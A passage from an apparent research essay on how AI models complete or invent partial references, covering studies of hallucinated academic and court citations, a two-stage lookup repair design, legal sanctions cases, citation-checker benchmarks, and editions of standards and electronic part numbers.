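Experiments without search show more directly how well models recall references from memory. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for ten references on each of 24 topics. Larger models did better, and nearly all did better on topics with more published work. The best, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 for accuracy and relevance on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. The researchers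 estimate that a model would need about 30 times as many parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic. These models could also choose references they remembered well, which an assistant can't do when the user has already named the paper.

In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) gave a small older model, gpt-4.1-mini, the title, authors and year of 50 papers about COVID-19. The model supplied 12 DOIs, all of them wrong, and left the other 38 blank.

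When a user gives a title and an author, the model has to fill in the remaining fields, which are the ones it is most likely to get wrong. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, checked 100 records that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory on computer science topics. Titles and first authors were accurate at lower citation counts than the other fields. Co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volumes and pages were unreliable even above that.

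Niimi also found that the accuracy of the year was unrelated to a paper's citation count, and concluded that models rarely memorise years. His prompt may have contributed to this result, because it asked for recent papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. All four faulty records that he examined in detail are dated 2023.

### One paper can have several correct records

A record can be wrong even if every detail in it is real, for example when it mixes two versions of a paper. "Generative adversarial nets", which introduced a method for generating images, appeared in conference proceedings in 2014. The journal *Communications of the ACM* republished it in 2020 as "Generative adversarial networks", in volume 63, pages 139–144. An assistant may cite either version, but a record with the year 2014 and the pages 139–144 describes neither. In Niimi's experiment, GPT-4.1 cited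 a nonexistent article by the same authors, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", in the journal's 2023 volume. Niimi suggests that similar records interfere with each other in the model's memory.

A preprint, the version of a paper that researchers post online before peer review, adds another record with its own date and often its own DOI. *Understanding DOIs for preprints* (openRxiv, 2025) explains that the DOI metadata for preprints on the biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv include their relationships to other items online. An assistant can use such a link to find the published version, but the link is often missing. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, found that arXiv's own data listed a journal version for 46.5% of its preprints. They identified journal versions for another 556,639 preprints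 across six servers by comparing first authors and titles. An assistant that finds no link therefore can't conclude that the paper is unpublished.

Rao and Callison-Burch accept a value if it matches any version of the paper in their reference data. This is fair to a model that cites the preprint throughout, but it can't detect a record that mixes details from different versions. If the data included both versions of the adversarial networks paper, a record with the year 2014 and the pages 139–144 would score as correct in both fields. Some of the 50.9% may be such mixtures.

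Their scoring can also be too strict. The reference data contained a preprint for only 5 of the original 247 AI papers, implausibly few in a field where posting preprints is routine. A model that cited a missing preprint consistently would lose points for its venue and DOI, and perhaps for its year. The AI model that judged unclear cases often treated a preprint's DOI as belonging to a different paper. A human annotator who reviewed 76 of its DOI decisions disagreed with 29, mainly for this reason.

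Mixing details from different versions of a paper matters less when checking a reference than when writing one. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify references, counts a year as wrong only if it is off by more than the usual gap between a preprint and its final version. Tay similarly doesn't treat a slightly wrong year as a sign of fabrication, and often traces it to databases such as Google Scholar that merge versions. This tolerance makes sense for deciding whether a paper exists, but an assistant writing a record should choose one version and take every field from it. The published version is a good default unless the user is quoting a passage or page from the preprint, and the assistant can state its choice in a few words.

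### A lookup followed by a separate revision

Rao and Callison-Burch tried to repair the records with clibib, a small program they built. Given a DOI or similar identifier, clibib requests the record from a server run by Zotero, a free reference manager, and tries Crossref if Zotero doesn't have it. The lookup is deterministic, meaning no language model writes or chooses any of the values.

In the single-stage design, GPT-5 and Claude could use clibib while they worked. They had to search the web for the paper's DOI or address, request the record and return it, all within one task. The two-stage design separated these jobs:

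1. The model writes a record using web search, as before.
2. A program looks up the paper in clibib.
3. The program compares the titles. It divides the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in both, ignoring common words, and stops if the result is below 0.3.
4. The model receives its own record and the database's record, with no search tools. If they describe the same paper, it must use the database's values and keep its own only where the database has none.

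The title check would have rejected GPT-5's substitute for the Yamashita paper. Excluding common words, the two titles have 11 distinct words between them and share only "radical" and "nephroureterectomy", which gives a score of 0.18. The check can't distinguish versions, since "Generative adversarial nets" and "Generative adversarial networks" score 0.5.

Both designs improved the share of correct fields. The percentages in parentheses show how many of the originally correct values were no longer correct afterwards:

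| Model | Web search only | Single-stage lookup | Lookup, then revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% (4.3%) | 92.5% (1.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% (5.3%) | 87.2% (0.4%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% (1.0%) |

With two stages, the share of fully correct records rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Rao and Callison-Burch report that this design made 0.8% of the values that were correct before the repair worse, compared with 4.8% (592 of 12,458) for the single stage. Both figures are shares of values, so they don't measure how many records got worse. The 0.8% includes Gemini, which the single-stage test left out, but the two-stage design also did better for GPT-5 and Claude.

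The comparison overstates the benefit of separating the jobs. In the single-stage test the models rewrote every record from scratch, and two attempts by the same model can differ even without a new tool. Some of the 592 losses may come from this ordinary variation. Repeating the original test would have measured it.

The two-stage program also took the paper's web address or DOI from the benchmark's own data and searched by title only if it had neither, whereas the single-stage models had to find the identifier themselves. This probably explains much of why the two-stage design corrected 57.1% of the values that GPT-5 had taken from the wrong source, while the single-stage design corrected 15.1%. A user who supplies only a title and an author doesn't provide an identifier. The developers warn on PyPI's *clibib* page that title searches can return incomplete or incorrect matches, and recommend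 finding the DOI first. The 78.3% is therefore better evidence of how well the repair works once somebody has identified the paper than of what an assistant would achieve from a title.

Another concern is that Rao and Callison-Burch used clibib to build much of the reference data, so an error in Zotero's records could count as a correct answer. They reply that the improvement was larger in the three fields where they also consulted other databases than in materials science, where they did not. That makes a large distortion less likely. But one of those databases, DBLP, matched only 22 of the 250 quantum computing papers in the original sample, so there was little independent checking in that field.

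The revision rule can itself mix fields from different versions of a paper. If a model has correctly described a journal article but the lookup returns the preprint, the model must adopt the preprint's year, venue and DOI, but it keeps the journal's volume and pages because the preprint has none. The scoring might count every field as correct. It would be safer to accept or reject the database record as a whole. A program could do that by copying the record once the title and version match, as in Szeider's direct export.

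Lookups also fail. In the single-stage test, 11.1% of them found nothing, rising to 14.7% for recent papers. When a lookup fails in either design, the model's own record stays unchanged and unmarked, so the user can't tell checked records from unchecked ones.

### What happens when users demand complete citations

A request for a full citation can lead a model to fill in fields it should leave blank. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. References were more often invalid or inconsistent when the citation requirements were stricter. Without such requirements, the systems made unsupported claims more often.

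Thirty-six documents, or nine per system if the researchers divided them evenly, are too few to give precise estimates for any one system or instruction. Part of the effect may also arise because a reference that must include a DOI has one more value that can be wrong.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested other demands on a larger scale, with 17,443 references that four older models produced without search. When they required papers from a particular range of years, the share they could verify fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. The models nearly always kept to the date range and the requested format, so the references looked as complete as before. But every range ended in 2025 and most were short, which pushed the models towards recent papers that their training data covered less well.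 The fall may be due more to the papers' recency than to the strictness of the date limit.

Other demands had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues asked for a survey with eight references instead of a paragraph with five, the share of Claude's references that were verified rose to 47.5%, while that of Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. A broader request may let a capable model cite more of the famous papers it has memorized, but a request to complete one particular reference doesn't let it choose the paper.

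Letting a model leave fields blank doesn't solve the problem by itself. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave any field empty if it was unsure, and 85 of its 100 records still contained false details. It is safer to fill fields only from retrieved records and mark the rest as unconfirmed. In BibTeX, the mark can go in the "note" field, which most styles print, so a co-author or editor could see "pages not confirmed: no database record found" in the finished reference list.

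## Court citations with missing or mismatched parts

A court citation gives the case name, volume, reporter, first page, court and year. It often also gives the exact page that supports the writer's point, which lawyers call the pincite. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), in which the decision begins on page 762 and the pincite is 767.

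A reader can often restore one of the other parts from the rest, but not the pincite. The rest shows only that the pincite can't be lower than 762, so a reader who has lost it must find the passage in the decision, using the quotation or claim that the citation supported.

Lawyers also shorten citations on purpose. After citing a case in full, they may write "*Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608–09", where "at" means that 608 is a pincite and not the case's first page. This is a partial reference on its own, but the full citation normally appears earlier in the same brief.

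A citation can look complete even when a part is missing. One brief cites *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, 370 F.3d 1223 (D.C. Cir. 2004), and adds that the court vacated the judgment on rehearing, at 391 F.3d 250. Without that addition, the citation would still lead to a real decision, but the reader wouldn't know that the judgment had been vacated. Lawyers find such problems with a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did to a decision. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the established citators come with paid subscriptions. Her article appears on the site of Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the free case database CourtListener and is building a free citator.

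### Blanks that lawyers leave on purpose

The Supreme Court publishes its decisions long before the bound volumes of *United States Reports* give them final page numbers. In the meantime, lawyers write "558 U.S. ___", or "___ U.S. ___" if they don't know the volume either. They usually add a second citation to a reporter that appears sooner. A brief from early 2010 might have cited *Mohawk Industries, Inc. v. Carpenter*, 558 U.S. ___, 130 S. Ct. 599 (2009), in which "S. Ct." is the commercial *Supreme Court Reporter*. Lawyers understand that the blank stands for a number they don't have yet, and they can still identify the case from the second citation.

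An assistant that fills in the blank page number may do well or badly, depending on the decision's date. A lookup will now return the page for *Mohawk*, 558 U.S. 100. A decision from last month may not have a page number yet, so any number the assistant supplied would be invented. A drafter may also type the same blank as a reminder to look something up later. The assistant can usually tell the two uses apart by checking whether the official page exists yet. If the user wants a faithful transcription of the 2010 brief, the blank should stay in either case.

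Lower-court decisions pose the same problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an order that a federal court in North Carolina issued on May 7, 2026, in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, and notes that the order will soon appear in the *Federal Supplement*. Until then, lawyers cite it by court, date and docket number (No. 2:25-CV-00041-M). The docket number covers the whole lawsuit, which can include dozens of orders, so lawyers use the exact date to identify the order until they have a page number.

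Many decisions are never published in a printed reporter, so lawyers often cite them by a number from a commercial database, such as 2006 WL 644442, where "WL" stands for Westlaw. If the last digit is missing, you can't work it out from the rest of the number, and you can't look up even the complete number in most free sources. The docket number and date can still lead to the decision, so an assistant has good reason to keep them when it tidies up a citation.

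### *Mata v. Avianca* and the cases since

The first famous case of invented citations began with a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. His lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and in June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two of the lawyers. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) identifies a similar ruling eight days earlier in *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, where a man without a lawyer had filed several fake citations.

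One of the invented decisions in *Mata* was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. ChatGPT gave it the citation 925 F.3d 1339, but that page is in the middle of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court. Judge Castel attached the fake opinion to his own as a warning. The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both imported its text, with links, and removed it a few days later.

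Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. The total counts court decisions, so it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge let pass without comment. It also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged.

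The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. The decline may shrink as he adds older decisions. Vaquill (2026), a vendor's blog, reported a total of 2,184 on October 10, so the database grew by 150 in about six weeks. That is more than the 117 decisions it had for the fourth quarter, which suggests that some of the additions were older. Even so, the decline is hard to reconcile with the claim by Liu and colleagues that such filings are "growing steadily".

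Courts are still penalizing lawyers for AI citation errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in late 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, a local lawyer who had received the filing at the last minute, took responsibility for its errors but was not fined. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed case-ending sanctions on another lawyer and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

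The earlier illustration assumed that a wrong completion does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. That ratio looks too low for court filings, where a wrong citation can bring such penalties and a right one saves only the few minutes a lookup takes. If the ratio is 99, an assistant should complete a citation from memory only when it is more than 99% sure.

### How often models invent or mismatch citations

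Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT produces bad citations when it drafts legal documents. They collected real filings with AI-generated errors, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model. One prompt described a woman's finances and asked for an objection to a ruling that she must pay court fees. The researchers checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations against CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted a citation as hallucinated if it matched no real case or if the name didn't belong to the case at that volume and page.

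The rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one bad citation at the 1.23% rate and a 74% chance at the 6.57% rate. The figures are compatible with Charlotin's explanation for the decline in 2026, since newer models have replaced GPT-5.1, but they show that a newer model doesn't always make fewer of these errors.

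The rise has no obvious cause, and the obscurity of the cited cases can't alone explain why GPT-5.1 did worse. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 later citations, and later models cited more obscure ones, which are harder to remember. But the GPT-4o releases cited the most obscure cases, with a median as low as 105, and had the lowest error rates.

These prompts asked for drafts, and none required a model to repair a damaged citation. As with papers, a model that drafts freely can choose cases it remembers well, which would tend to make completion harder than drafting. But the surviving half of a citation narrows the possibilities in a way that a drafting prompt doesn't. The 6.57% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often an assistant would complete a partial citation wrongly. Still, a model that can attach the wrong name to a page while drafting can make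 the same kind of mistake when a user supplies the page and asks for the name.

### A real citation under the wrong name

One of the study's examples is "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)", but the volume and page numbers lead to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, an asbestos case that begins on page 346. The court and year also match *Malcolm*. A program that checks only whether 995 F.2d 348 leads to a real decision would accept the citation, and so would a hurried reader who clicked the link and saw a Second Circuit opinion from 1993.

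According to UNC Law Library, the professional databases Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case mentioned in a judge's opinion to the real case with the same citation. Westlaw now warns at the top of such opinions that they discuss "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools" and that links for these are unavailable. Lexis is introducing a similar warning and plans to specify what is wrong with each citation, such as a fictional name paired with a real but unrelated page.

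Comparing the name in the citation with the name in the database reveals a mismatch, but it doesn't show whether the citation's name or numbers are wrong. The writer may have meant *Malcolm* and typed the wrong name, or meant a grand jury case and typed the wrong numbers, or a model may have invented the combination. If the surrounding sentence concerns grand juries, the assistant can rule out *Malcolm*, but searching for the name is unlikely to identify the right case because many decisions are titled some version of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas." The assistant should then report that the page belongs to *Malcolm* and ask where the citation came from.

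Human errors are often easier to repair. Liu and colleagues' agent checked briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had missed. One brief had "Plyer v. Doe" instead of *Plyler v. Doe*, and another had 624 F.3d instead of 642 F.3d. A third cited 587 U.S. 460 instead of 567 U.S. 460, the first page of *Miller v. Alabama*. When a citation gives that name and the year 2012, changing one digit makes every part agree, so an assistant can reasonably correct it as long as it tells the user. No small change is known to make the parts of the grand jury citation agree.

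### What an automated checker catches

To test whether AI can find such errors, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 texts are statements, most of them wrong, by older language models about what a case decided. Of the 4,499 citations in the set, 1,107 have one of five kinds of error.

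The researchers gave several models an agent program with access to CourtListener and web search, and up to 30 steps per text. The agent keeps a written record of each citation, quotation and claim, and labels it correct, hallucinated or pending. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.8. The table gives recall, the share of planted or known errors that each system found in the 390 texts set aside for testing:

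| Kind of error | Example or method | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | A reporter that doesn't exist, with random numbers | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | *Boone v. Vinson* at the page of *Cinel v. Connick* | 100.0% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | Page 511 of a decision instead of 514 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced by synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
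| Misrepresented content | A claim that the case doesn't support | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The perfect scores in the first row come from an easy test, because the planted citations use reporters that have never existed, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". ChatGPT's "Varghese" citation in *Mata* used a real volume of a real reporter. The second row is closer to that case, but the researchers usually substituted the name of an unrelated case, which is also easy to catch by looking up the citation.

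The paper gives Claude Code's 3.6% for pincites a margin of 14 points, which suggests that one of the two figures is a misprint. The margin is more likely to be the mistake, because the 3.6% fits the system's overall recall of 62.8%, which would have been several points higher if the system had found even a third of the wrong pincites.

Citation errors involving real cases now matter more in practice. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit's remark in February that the problem often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents had found fabricated quotations in a brief. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Under the benchmark's categories, this changed the error from a misquotation to a misrepresentation,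 which both systems in the table are worse at finding.

### Recall and false alarms

Overall, the GPT-5 agent found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% for the same model without tools. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were right, was only 40.8%. The F1 score combines the two into one number that is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.55

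The F1 of 55.0% doesn't show that the checker misses few errors but raises many false alarms. The published percentages imply that it found 265 of the 314 errors in the test texts and raised roughly 385 false alarms, about one per text.

The paper's abstract gives this 55.0% as the result for the latest models, but its conclusion gives the best F1 as 68.8%. Both numbers are right, and the higher one is for Claude Code, which had a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%. It found about 197 errors and raised about 60 false alarms. The GPT-5 agent found 68 more errors but raised about 320 more false alarms, or nearly five for each additional error.

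F1 gives equal weight to flagging a good citation and missing a bad one, but a lawyer may not. Someone about to file a brief might gladly look up five good citations to catch one more bad one. But if the GPT-5 agent deleted or "corrected" every citation it flagged, most of its changes would damage citations that had been right.

False alarms would also make up a larger share of warnings in ordinary use, because about a quarter of the benchmark's citations contain errors and a careful lawyer's brief has far fewer. A brief might have 100 citations, five of them wrong. If each system raised false alarms at the same rate per correct citation as in the test, the GPT-5 agent would find about four of the errors and raise about 35 false alarms, while Claude Code would find about three and raise six. A lawyer might well stop reading the GPT-5 agent's list before reaching the real errors.

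Many false alarms start with a failed lookup. The test texts contained 132 correct citations that couldn't be found on CourtListener, mostly because they used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller Google model, labeled 65.9% of them hallucinated, compared with 25.0% for the GPT-5 agent and 10.9% for Claude Code. The GPT-5 agent confirmed 40 from other sources, such as a court document that cited the same case, and left 33 pending. "Pending" is the right label when a search has found neither the case nor any evidence against the citation.

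Claude Code often avoided the problem by searching for the case by its content. This can confirm that the decision exists, but it doesn't check the Westlaw number, so a wrong number could pass. In 39.7% of the texts, the GPT-5 agent looked up the same citation more than once, usually after the first attempt had found nothing. An assistant needs a limit after which it stops searching and records what it tried.

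### Pages that free databases don't show

A person without a subscription may be unable to check the pincite even with the right case open. Free databases often hold the text a court released on the day of the decision, but the page numbers lawyers cite come from the reporter printed later. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no page numbers or no usable text.

The GPT-5 agent had this problem with "*Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608–09". It first looked up 130 S. Ct. 608 and found nothing, because CourtListener lists cases by their first page. It then tried 130 S. Ct. 599, which it may have remembered or seen elsewhere in the text, and found *Mohawk*. This is a safe way to use parametric memory because the agent used the database to confirm that the number belonged to the right case. The agent also found both quotations in the opinion, but CourtListener's copy had no page markers, so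 the agent left the pincite pending and added, "do not treat the pincite as wrong on this basis".

Liu and colleagues blame missing page numbers for the poor results on pincites. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, shows that models also make errors when they have the text of the cited page. He gave 14 model configurations a passage from a brief or a court opinion, along with the cited page, and asked whether the citation supported the passage. When he had replaced the case with an unrelated one, the models caught the error at least 93% of the time. When he had changed only the page within the same case, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic, even if it didn't support the point.

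Both studies tested GPT-5. It caught 77.0% of the wrong pincites in Verma's briefs when given the page, against 52.8% in the Princeton test's briefs, where it had to find the page itself. The two sets of briefs differ, but the gap suggests that access to the page would help. In court opinions, however, it caught only 55.5% even when given the page.

Among the newer models, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 59.8% of the invalid citations in court opinions and wrongly flagged 13.1% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4.1% but caught just 36.5%. Telling the models to check the cited page specifically led them to catch more invalid citations but also to flag more valid ones. Some of the apparent misses may be reasonable, since a neighboring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

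A missing pincite is therefore hard to restore even with full access. If the user has an exact quotation, a text search will find the page, provided the copy has page numbers. If the user has only a claim, the assistant must judge which page supports it, and Verma's results suggest it will too easily accept a page that is only on the same topic. It would do better to quote the passage it relied on beside the proposed page number, so the user can judge.

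Leaving out the pincite is also risky. In *SASC v. School Supply Connection*, an Ohio federal court warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without one. A person with no lawyer and no Westlaw account may have to meet that demand with only an unpaginated copy of the opinion. The federal courts' records system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a single query. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal reasoned that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search" there. Liu and colleagues point out that American courts can't assume checking is that easy.

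An assistant can still give such a user the case name, docket number, court and date, quote the passage, and write "[page not confirmed: free copy has no page numbers]" where the pincite belongs. Many public law libraries let visitors use Westlaw or Lexis for free, and the user can find the page there in a minute or two by using the quotation.

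## Standard numbers without an edition and part numbers without a suffix

Standard numbers and part numbers can look complete when they aren't, unlike a legal citation such as "558 U.S. ___", where a blank marks the missing page number. "ISO 9001" is the ordinary name of a quality management standard, but ISO has published six editions under that name. "ATmega328P" likewise names a processor that Microchip sells under about a dozen order codes. If an assistant adds a year or a suffix to either one, the result will usually identify a real item, so the main danger is a wrong match, and checking that the item exists won't reveal it.

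### What a missing year means

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rules for drafting international standards, defines what it means to leave the year out of a reference. If a reference has a year, only that edition applies; otherwise the latest edition applies, including any amendments. Electric Book Works' *Normative references*, a template for standards from the engineering association IEEE, has almost the same wording.

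The eighth edition of the Directives, from 2018, contains both kinds of reference. It cites ISO 690, on bibliographic references, without a year. In 2018 that meant the 2010 edition and now it means the 2021 one, although nobody has changed the text. It cites ISO/IEC Guide 2:2004 with a year and copies definitions from numbered entries in it, such as entry 3.2 for "standard". A new edition could renumber those entries, which is why the Directives require a year whenever one standard cites a particular clause, table or figure of another. (A ninth edition replaced the eighth in 2021, and JISC/JSA (2026), Japan's standards bodies, were still citing it this year.)

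When an assistant adds a year to a reference to a whole standard, it changes what the reference means, even if the year is right. In 2024 ISO amended its management standards, adding two sentences about climate change. From then on "ISO 9001" included those sentences, but "ISO 9001:2015", read strictly, did not. Global ACI, an international body for the organizations that accredit certifiers, avoids the problem by writing "ISO 9001:2015, including Amendment 1:2024".

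If a user is drafting a procedure that should always follow the latest edition of a standard, the assistant should leave the reference undated. It can mention separately which edition is current and when it checked.

### A clause number that changed its subject

A reference to a clause needs a year, and the newest year may be wrong. Suppose a 2012 supply contract requires "design reviews in accordance with ISO 9001, clause 7.3", and a user asks an assistant to complete the reference. ISO (2026) launched a new edition on September 16, so an assistant that looks up the latest one might write "ISO 9001:2026, clause 7.3".

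That would attach the design reviews to a clause about staff awareness. BSI's *Mapping between the requirements of ISO 9001:2008 and ISO FDIS 9001:2015*, which the British standards body compiled from the final draft of the 2015 edition, shows what happened:

| Subject | Clause in 2008 | Clause in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Purchasing | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| Awareness | part of 6.2.2 | 7.3 |
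| Internal communication | 5.5.3 | 7.4 |

*The Standard You Stopped Reading In 1996 Just Rewrote Your 2030 Audit*, Trevino's trade column for medical device makers, says the 2026 edition keeps the 2015 clause structure. The new edition also requires people to be aware of their role in quality culture and ethical conduct, which has even less to do with reviewing a design.

Clause 7.3 covered design in both the 2000 and 2008 editions, and by 2012 the 2008 edition had replaced the earlier one. An assistant could therefore write "ISO 9001:2008, clause 7.3" and add that it inferred the edition from the subject and the contract's date.

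If the user wants to bring the contract up to date, changing the numbers may not be enough. The 2008 edition had separate clauses for design review, verification and validation, and BSI maps all three to 8.3.4. The old clause on preventive action no longer exists. Its nearest successor is 6.1, on risks and opportunities, and Trevino reports that ISO restructured that clause again in 2026.

BSI's guide is also inconsistent about clause 7.3. Its old-to-new table matches the clause's heading to 8.2.4 and 8.5, which cover changed requirements and production. Its new-to-old table matches 7.3 to 8.3, which is clearly right. An assistant that used only the first table would get the wrong answer, so it should also compare the clause titles.

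### A correct reference to a superseded edition

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, describes a mistake in its first version. That version cited IEEE 1012-2016, a standard for checking that systems, software and hardware meet their requirements and suit their purpose. A check of the references on August 24, 2026 confirmed the DOI, but IEEE (2025) had already published a replacement, 1012-2024, on August 22, 2025.

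The DOI did identify the document that Soldani had cited. A DOI keeps leading to the same edition after a new one appears, because people still need to find old editions. Confirming the DOI shows that the reference is correct, but finding out whether the edition is current requires looking for a successor, preferably in the publisher's own catalogue. Other catalogues can be out of date. The engineering database GlobalSpec gives the DOI of the 2016 edition, IEEE (2017), and lists its status as "active", but gives no date for that status.

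Soldani used AI agents to draft and audit the book, but in his account of the error he doesn't say whether an agent, a script or a person made the check. The case therefore shows how checking can fail, but it doesn't measure how well models do it. An assistant whose only tool was a DOI lookup could make the same mistake.

The year in an IEEE standard's number can also differ from its year of publication. IEEE 1012-2024 came out in 2025, and 1012-2016 came out in 2017 and has "2017" in its DOI. An assistant that had only the number 1012 and a publication date might write "IEEE 1012-2025", a fabricated reference. It should copy the whole designation from the catalogue rather than assemble one from separate fields.

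Soldani's build program now rejects any superseded edition of IEEE 1012, which prevents this error from recurring but doesn't catch outdated editions of other standards. In November he also checked with the issuer of every cited standard to confirm its identity, its edition and whether it was still current. This check is the more general remedy, but it needs to be repeated because standards change, and IEEE has already authorized another project to revise 1012.

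Even the right edition can be hard to check in detail, because ISO sells its standards and an assistant may see only the public catalogue. Soldani used ISO's public list of clauses to fix clause numbers for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI, in seven table rows and one worked example. For about 25 identifiers from the security standard ISO/IEC 27001:2022, he could find only secondary summaries, so he kept the identifiers but noted that he hadn't confirmed them against the standard. An assistant could mark unresolved references in the same way.

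### When an older edition is the right one

A law or a certificate may tie the user to an edition that isn't the newest. The US Food and Drug Administration's quality rule for medical devices adopts ISO 13485:2016. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a federal rule that adopts a publication this way covers only the approved edition. Trevino points out that if ISO revises 13485, the agency will have to make a new rule or keep the 2016 text. An assistant asked which edition the rule requires should therefore look in the rule, not in ISO's catalogue.

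Organizations certified to ISO 9001:2015 have three years to move to the 2026 edition, so when a supplier says in December 2026 that it is "certified to ISO 9001", its certificate is very probably for the 2015 edition. If an assistant changes this to "certified to ISO 9001:2026", it is probably making a false claim about the supplier. The certificate names the edition, so the assistant should ask for a copy or leave the year out.

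### What the suffix of a part number fixes

Microchip's order codes for the ATmega328P show how much a few letters can settle. The letters after the hyphen give the package and the temperature range, and a final R means that the chips come on a reel of tape for an assembly machine:

| Order code | Package | Rated temperature | On a reel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATmega328P-PU | 28 legs that go through the board | −40 to 85 °C | No |
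| ATmega328P-AU | 32 leads on the surface | −40 to 85 °C | No |
| ATmega328P-AUR | 32 leads on the surface | −40 to 85 °C | Yes |
| ATmega328P-AN | 32 leads on the surface | −40 to 105 °C | No |
| ATmega328P-MU | 32 pads under a 5 mm square body | −40 to 85 °C | No |
| ATmega328P-MMH | 28 pads under a 4 mm square body | −40 to 85 °C | No |

Confusing AU with AUR is nearly harmless on the board because the chip is the same, but a buyer who wanted five chips could end up with a full reel. Replacing AU with AN is usually safe too, since AN tolerates more heat, but replacing AN with AU could put a chip in an enclosure hotter than its rating allows. An MU chip won't fit a board designed for AU because its contacts don't line up with the copper. MU and MMH are easy to confuse, and they don't fit each other's boards either.

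A wrong package becomes obvious when somebody tries to solder it, but some parts with the wrong suffix still fit the board. Texas Instruments sells the LM1117 voltage regulator as the LM1117MP-3.3 and the LM1117MP-5.0, which have the same package and pin layout but supply 3.3 and 5 volts. If an assistant completes "LM1117MP" with "-5.0" for a board that needs 3.3 volts, the part will solder normally but may destroy other chips when the board is first powered on.

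If a purchase order lacks the suffix, the assistant should check the design files before asking the user. The footprint (the pattern of copper contacts drawn for the part) may narrow the choice to AU, AUR, AN and the reel version of AN. The operating temperature and assembly method then determine which of these is right. For the regulator, the voltage label on the output wire in the circuit diagram will often be enough.

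A wrong suffix in an order for an existing board may mean only a return and a delay. If the wrong suffix gets into the design, the manufacturer has to make the board again, which Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *DRCY*, put at tens of thousands of dollars and weeks to months of delay. Since looking up the suffix takes about a minute, guessing in that case is worthwhile only if the assistant is well over 99% sure.

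### Tools that record or look up the missing part

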